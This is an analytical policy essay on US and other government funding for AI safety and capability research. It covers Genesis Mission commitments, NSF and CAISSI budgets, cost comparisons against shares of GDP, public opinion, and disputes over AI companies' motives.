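Safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, need particular care because more capable models may score better simply by understanding the questions better. To check for this, testers could run a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark on the same 50 models. If the correlation between the scores is 0.9, differences in capability account for 81% of the variation in the safety scores (0.9 squared), and paying researchers to raise those scores may mostly pay for capability. A better test would be to apply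 a safety method to one copy of a model and compare it with an untreated copy on both benchmarks. A method that halves dangerous actions and leaves capability unchanged is a good candidate for public money.

The same comparison would show how far a project advances capability, which may be more useful to know than its exact effect on safety. Gan compared 13 assumptions about how safety research works and looked for one fixed plan that would do reasonably well under all of them. Under the main budget, and if customers could use all the freed chips, the chosen plan could leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than it would be under a plan made with full knowledge. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advanced capability would eliminate that gap, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it. This ranking comes from a small set of assumed cases,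 but testing for side effects on capability is cheap enough to require of any project that receives a large grant.

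## What governments have been asked to spend, and what they spend

Most of the large sums that people have asked the American government to spend on AI would go mainly to capability research, and the usual reason given is competition with China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, called for federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That is about 0.1% of current US GDP, which is roughly $31 trillion. The commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its final report treated AI as a contest that the United States could lose to China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also cited this rivalry when it proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, but it did not say how much to invest.

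The economist Samuel Hammond used the same name for a programme with a different aim. In *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, a Politico article from May 2023, he argued that because the technology itself was dangerous, the government should bring the leading companies together to work on safety and have them train and test the riskiest models in secure, state-owned data centres. This is the catastrophe argument, but some of the money could still make AI more capable, because companies could also use those data centres to train more powerful models.

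Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it was public and civilian. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the first chief AI officer of the Defense Department. They think that a secret military project would make Americans distrust AI and could provoke a militarised race that China might win, since China is good at building power stations and data centres quickly. Their own programme would have seven parts:

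- spreading AI through the economy,
- civilian uses such as education and health care,
- research on approaches that companies neglect,
- safety and security research,
- a national data infrastructure,
- more electricity,
- diplomacy with China.

Only one of the seven aims in Chessen and Martell's proposal is safety research, which they justify mainly by the need to keep public trust and stop rivals from stealing valuable models. They put the cost of Apollo and the Manhattan Project at about 0.4% of GDP a year, or $100 billion today, although each programme reached that share only in its peak year. They do not show that AGI needs a similar sum. Despite its name, their proposal is less like Apollo than like the less successful energy research of the 1970s, because it has several aims and needs private buyers.

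Chessen and Martell also reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. They expect the country that applies AI most widely to gain the most. That expectation is a good reason to fund training and help for small businesses, but it weakens the case for spending heavily to build AGI first.

Schmidt later opposed a state-led AI race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), he, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned that a rival would sabotage an American bid for dominance, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and with strikes on data centres if those failed. They still want the government to spend money on competing with rivals, for example on making AI chips in the United States. They object to a crash programme that threatens other states, and that position is compatible with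 the broad research funding that Schmidt's commission wanted in 2021.

### The Genesis Mission

The government has so far chosen a smaller programme with a different purpose. President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The White House extended it to more than 15 agencies in July 2026 (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). One of its aims is to double the productivity of the country's research budget, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). If the gains appear as slowly as those Fieldhouse and Mertens measured, nobody will be able to check soon whether the programme has met that aim.

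Rivalry is part of the official reason for the mission. Darío Gil, who leads it, warned in April that the United States must not fall behind China in using AI for science. "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time," he said, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Most of the projects are ordinary science and engineering, such as studying chronic disease, planning electricity grids and designing semiconductors. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reports that one project will use AI to speed up the design and testing of conventional and nuclear weapons components. The mission is therefore mainly capability research, though it is not a race to AGI.

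The $5 billion is the sum of agencies' commitments, and much of it may not be new money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that it would come from the budgets of the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Defense Department planned to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, but Congress has not yet passed a regular budget for fiscal 2027.

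Scientists clearly want the money. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research in biggest federal science* that the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, a success rate of less than 6%. That rate suggests that more good projects were available, but many applicants may have relabelled existing work to fit the only programme that was growing.

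On 8 October, eleven companies added pledges of computing and software credits, not cash, valued at $2.4 billion. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that the White House did not say how long the companies have to deliver the credits or how it calculated their value. If the companies used list prices, the credits cost them less than $2.4 billion to provide. It's also unclear how they will reserve computing power for scientists when paying customers want more than they can get.

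### Requests and appropriations

The White House requests money each year, but Congress decides how much to appropriate. The two have differed widely over the NSF, which has funded much of the basic research behind today's AI. For 2026 the administration wanted to cut the agency by 57%, but Congress agreed on $8.8 billion, a slight decrease (FedScoop, *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*). For 2027 the administration requested $4.0 billion, a cut of about 55%. The Senate Appropriations Committee's proposal from November again includes $8.8 billion for the agency, according to the summary *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

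Neither figure for 2027 is law. Congress had passed no regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, and a temporary measure funds the government until 11 December. Even after Congress appropriates money, researchers may not get it on time. At the July hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up, and he said he did not know the details.

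The requested cut is hard to reconcile with the rivalry argument, because it would remove $4.8 billion a year from open civilian research. If each dollar yields $7.43 in output, as Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate, the country would lose about $36 billion in output for each year of the cut. The NSF's own return may differ, but Genesis would have to be unusually productive to make up the loss. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, told Liu that Genesis was useful but no substitute for the NSF, and that future advances in AI might come from biologists or mathematicians.

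### Budgets for safety

The main American body for testing advanced AI is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

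Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* reports that Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in 2026, of which up to $10 million was for the center. The $55 million is not a total for publicly funded safety research, because other agencies also pay for research that makes AI more reliable, mixed in with their other work. Not all of it is safety research either, since measuring how well AI systems perform helps people who want to make them more powerful.

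Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has sponsored a bill that would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. He believes it needs closer to $100 million and proposed that figure in an amendment, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would require. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's leading Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Kratsios agreed that the center could use more money, chiefly because skilled testers can earn far more in private companies.

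The center has lacked stable leadership as well as money. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Its staff had also begun to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials will suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that the president's attention will bring a larger budget. The center's research is much less likely to make companies' models safer if nobody outside the government can read it.

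Britain's counterpart to CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, has roughly $80 million a year, about eight times as much. Relative to the size of each economy, it is about 60 times as much. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers, with contributions from other governments, companies and charities. The fund is closer to what Jones and other supporters of safety research have in mind than most of CAISI's work, because testing a model shows whether it is dangerous but does not make it safe.

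The European Union and China have announced larger sums for AI capability. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. That is about 0.1% of one year's EU GDP, though it includes private investment and will take years to spend. China's 60 billion yuan fund is also an investment fund rather than a research budget.

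### Since the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats could not pass an AI law against Trump's wishes without many Republican votes.

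Most measures under discussion would set rules rather than fund research. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful AI models before release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bills on subjects including data centres, chip exports and the safety of advanced models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes independent safety tests, government power to block unsafe models and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a new model to develop its successor.

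All of these would affect how much research the government needs to buy. A law requiring safety tests makes companies pay for some of the work, but the government must still check the results. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could release its model anyway if officials missed their deadline, so a staff shortage would weaken the law.

Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that Congress could get such staff by putting funding for CAISSI into a bill that the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill or one that keeps the government open. This seems more promising than a separate law, because the sums are tiny compared with the rest of such a bill and both parties have shown interest. Gottheimer also wants more money for the federal cybersecurity agency, which helps hospitals, water systems and electricity grids defend themselves.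 That would pay mostly for protection rather than research, but it would help somewhat against human attackers even if AI agents never became a serious threat.

### How far this is from 0.1% or 1% of GDP

The table uses a US GDP of $31 trillion. The Genesis figures are totals for more than one year or for an unknown period, and the others are annual.

| Item | Amount | Status | Purpose | Stated reason | Share of GDP |
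|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | $32 billion by 2026 | Proposed in 2021 | Mostly capability | Rivalry with China | 0.10% |
| Chessen and Martell's programme | About $100 billion at Apollo's scale | Suggested in 2025 | Mostly capability, some safety | Rivalry, public benefits | 0.32% |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Committed by agencies | AI for science | Discovery, rivalry | 0.016% |
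| Company credits for Genesis | $2.4 billion | Pledged | Computing and software | Discovery | 0.008% |
| NSF, 2026 | $8.8 billion | Appropriated | Research in all sciences | Progress in science | 0.028% |
| NSF, 2027 | $4.0 billion | Requested | Research in all sciences | Progress in science | 0.013% |
| NIST's work on AI, 2026 | At least $55 million | Appropriated | Measurement and standards | Reliable AI | 0.0002% |
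| CAISSI, 2026 (part of NIST's sum) | $10 million | Appropriated | Testing and standards | Safety and security | 0.00003% |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | Passed by a House committee | CAISSI | Safety and security | 0.00006% |
| Obernolte's preferred figure | $100 million | Suggested, then withdrawn | CAISSI | Safety and security | 0.0003% |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Annual budget | Testing and safety research | Safety and security | 0.002% of UK GDP |

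Spending 0.1% of US GDP on safety research would cost $31 billion a year, 3,100 times CAISI's budget. Spending 1%, the level in Jones's abstract, would cost 31,000 times that budget. If all of NIST's AI work counts as safety research, the ratios fall to about 560 and 5,600. If other agencies together spend ten times as much as NIST, which is a generous guess, the total would be about $600 million, and 0.1% of GDP would still be about 50 times that.

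So no plausible way of counting closes the gap, but whether 0.1% is the right target depends on how much danger the money would remove. With the loss of all American lives valued at $3,300 trillion, spending $31 billion a year for ten years would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction over that decade by 0.0094 percentage points. The next table compares this with the ten-year risks that the 2022 forecasts imply for 2031 to 2050. This comparison ignores discounting, smaller disasters and losses in other countries.

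| Annual spending | Reduction needed over ten years | Share of the AI experts' risk (0.5%) | Share of the superforecasters' risk (0.015%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | 0.0094 points | 2% | 63% |
| 1% of GDP | 0.094 points | 19% | More than the whole risk |

Someone who trusts the AI experts could reasonably support spending 0.1% of GDP, if researchers can use that much well. Those who trust the superforecasters instead should doubt that 0.1% is justified and, on this calculation, should reject 1% however good the research is.

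Smaller increases need much less agreement. CAISSI's $10 million budget equals the value of one statistical life, so it pays for itself if it prevents one expected American death a year. A $100 million budget would have to prevent ten. Shulman and Thornley's package includes up to $10 billion for AI over a decade, or up to $1 billion a year. The maximum is only 0.003% of GDP, but 100 times CAISSI's current budget and 18 times NIST's whole budget for AI.

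People who want more safety research sometimes compare its funding with the defence budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $1.072 trillion for the Defense Department in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). At that rate the department would spend CAISSI's annual budget in about five minutes. The comparison shows that the country could easily afford more safety research, but it doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve, and most of the defence budget pays for soldiers, weapons and equipment rather than research.

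### What voters want, and what they would pay

Americans have become wary of AI. Two-thirds of midterm voters thought it would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if development slows down.

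These answers support regulation more clearly than they support a research budget. "Harm" can mean lost jobs, fraud or higher electricity bills as well as extinction. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. As Wiblin describes it, the question about rules mentioned slower development but not China, and some respondents might have answered differently if they had first read that slower development would let China take the lead.

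None of these questions included a price either. Someone who approves of safety research when no cost is stated may object to a tax for it. Spending 0.1% of GDP would cost about $90 a year per American, and spending 1% would cost about $900, compared with 3 cents for CAISSI.

A survey of willingness to pay would describe a specific programme and how much it lowers the risk, then ask people whether they would accept a tax to fund it, with the amount varying from person to person. The reduction in risk should also vary. For example, half of the sample could consider a programme that lowers the chance of extinction over ten years by 0.01 percentage points, and the other half one that lowers it by 0.1 points. At $10 million per life, these reductions are worth $1,000 and $10,000 per person, or $100 and $1,000 a year. If the second group would pay about ten times as much as the first, the answers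 would be useful for setting a budget.

They might well fail this test. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have named a sum that expressed their concern about birds, whatever the number. Surveys about AI could easily produce the same pattern, since a change of 0.01 percentage points is harder to imagine than 2,000 birds. Respondents might also refuse to pay because they think the companies should, and their refusal would then be poor evidence of how much they value their own safety.

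### Who gains from the warnings?

AI companies are likely to receive the public money, and they are also the main source of information about the danger and the race with China. Critics say they use the race to win subsidies and avoid rules. According to The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives Musk*, Trump has called concerns about AI safety a hoax and warned that tougher restrictions would make the United States lose to China. Mother Jones accuses him of replacing public research institutions with companies that have curried favour with him. It notes that the technology executives who received national medals at the October summit had all contributed to Trump or to Republican causes.

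The charge about subsidies fits the Genesis Mission only loosely, because so far the best-known transfer has been a gift from companies to the government. The gift may still benefit the companies, since scientists who build their methods on one company's free credits are likely to become its customers when the credits run out. The government also loses some independence from companies it may need to regulate. But donations and medals do not show that the policy exists for the companies' benefit, and Trump could favour light rules simply because he believes they help growth.

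Rivalry with China can also cost companies money. Members of both parties want stricter controls on exports of AI chips, which would reduce Nvidia's sales, and Gottheimer presents his mandatory reviews as national security measures. A lobbyist who cites China against every rule should therefore have to explain why the same rivalry does not justify these measures.

Other critics say that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies just as well. A product that might end civilisation sounds powerful, which may impress investors, and a rich company can follow strict rules more easily than a new competitor can. Amodei is an obvious target for this suspicion. He has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and his company was preparing to sell its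 shares to the public in November. He also used the rivalry argument in his outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* reports that he rejected a halt to AI development partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first.

Defenders can reply that Amodei has made real sacrifices. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is better evidence of sincerity than supporting a waiting period for every company, which would keep the leading companies ahead. Many people who give similar warnings, including university researchers, have no AI company to promote, though some would benefit from safety grants. Critics who find Amodei's proposals too weak take the danger more seriously than he does. One of them, Representative Greg Casar, wants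 to ban AI that people cannot control.

The companies and their allies also spend heavily on politics, on both sides of the debate over regulation. Public First, an Anthropic-backed group that wants stricter regulation, says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. The two sums together are nearly 12 times CAISSI's annual budget. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First supported won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future supported, though many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

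The dispute over motives matters most when a government decides whom to fund. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase funding for CAISSI. Public testing could save the company money and reassure its customers, but it could also reveal faults it would rather not publicise. Congress could remove most of the suspicion that the funding is a subsidy by charging developers for the tests. A levy of $100 million a year would equal less than 2% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and related infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. The law would have to fix the amount in advance, because testers who depended on voluntary payments from companies would have a reason to be lenient.
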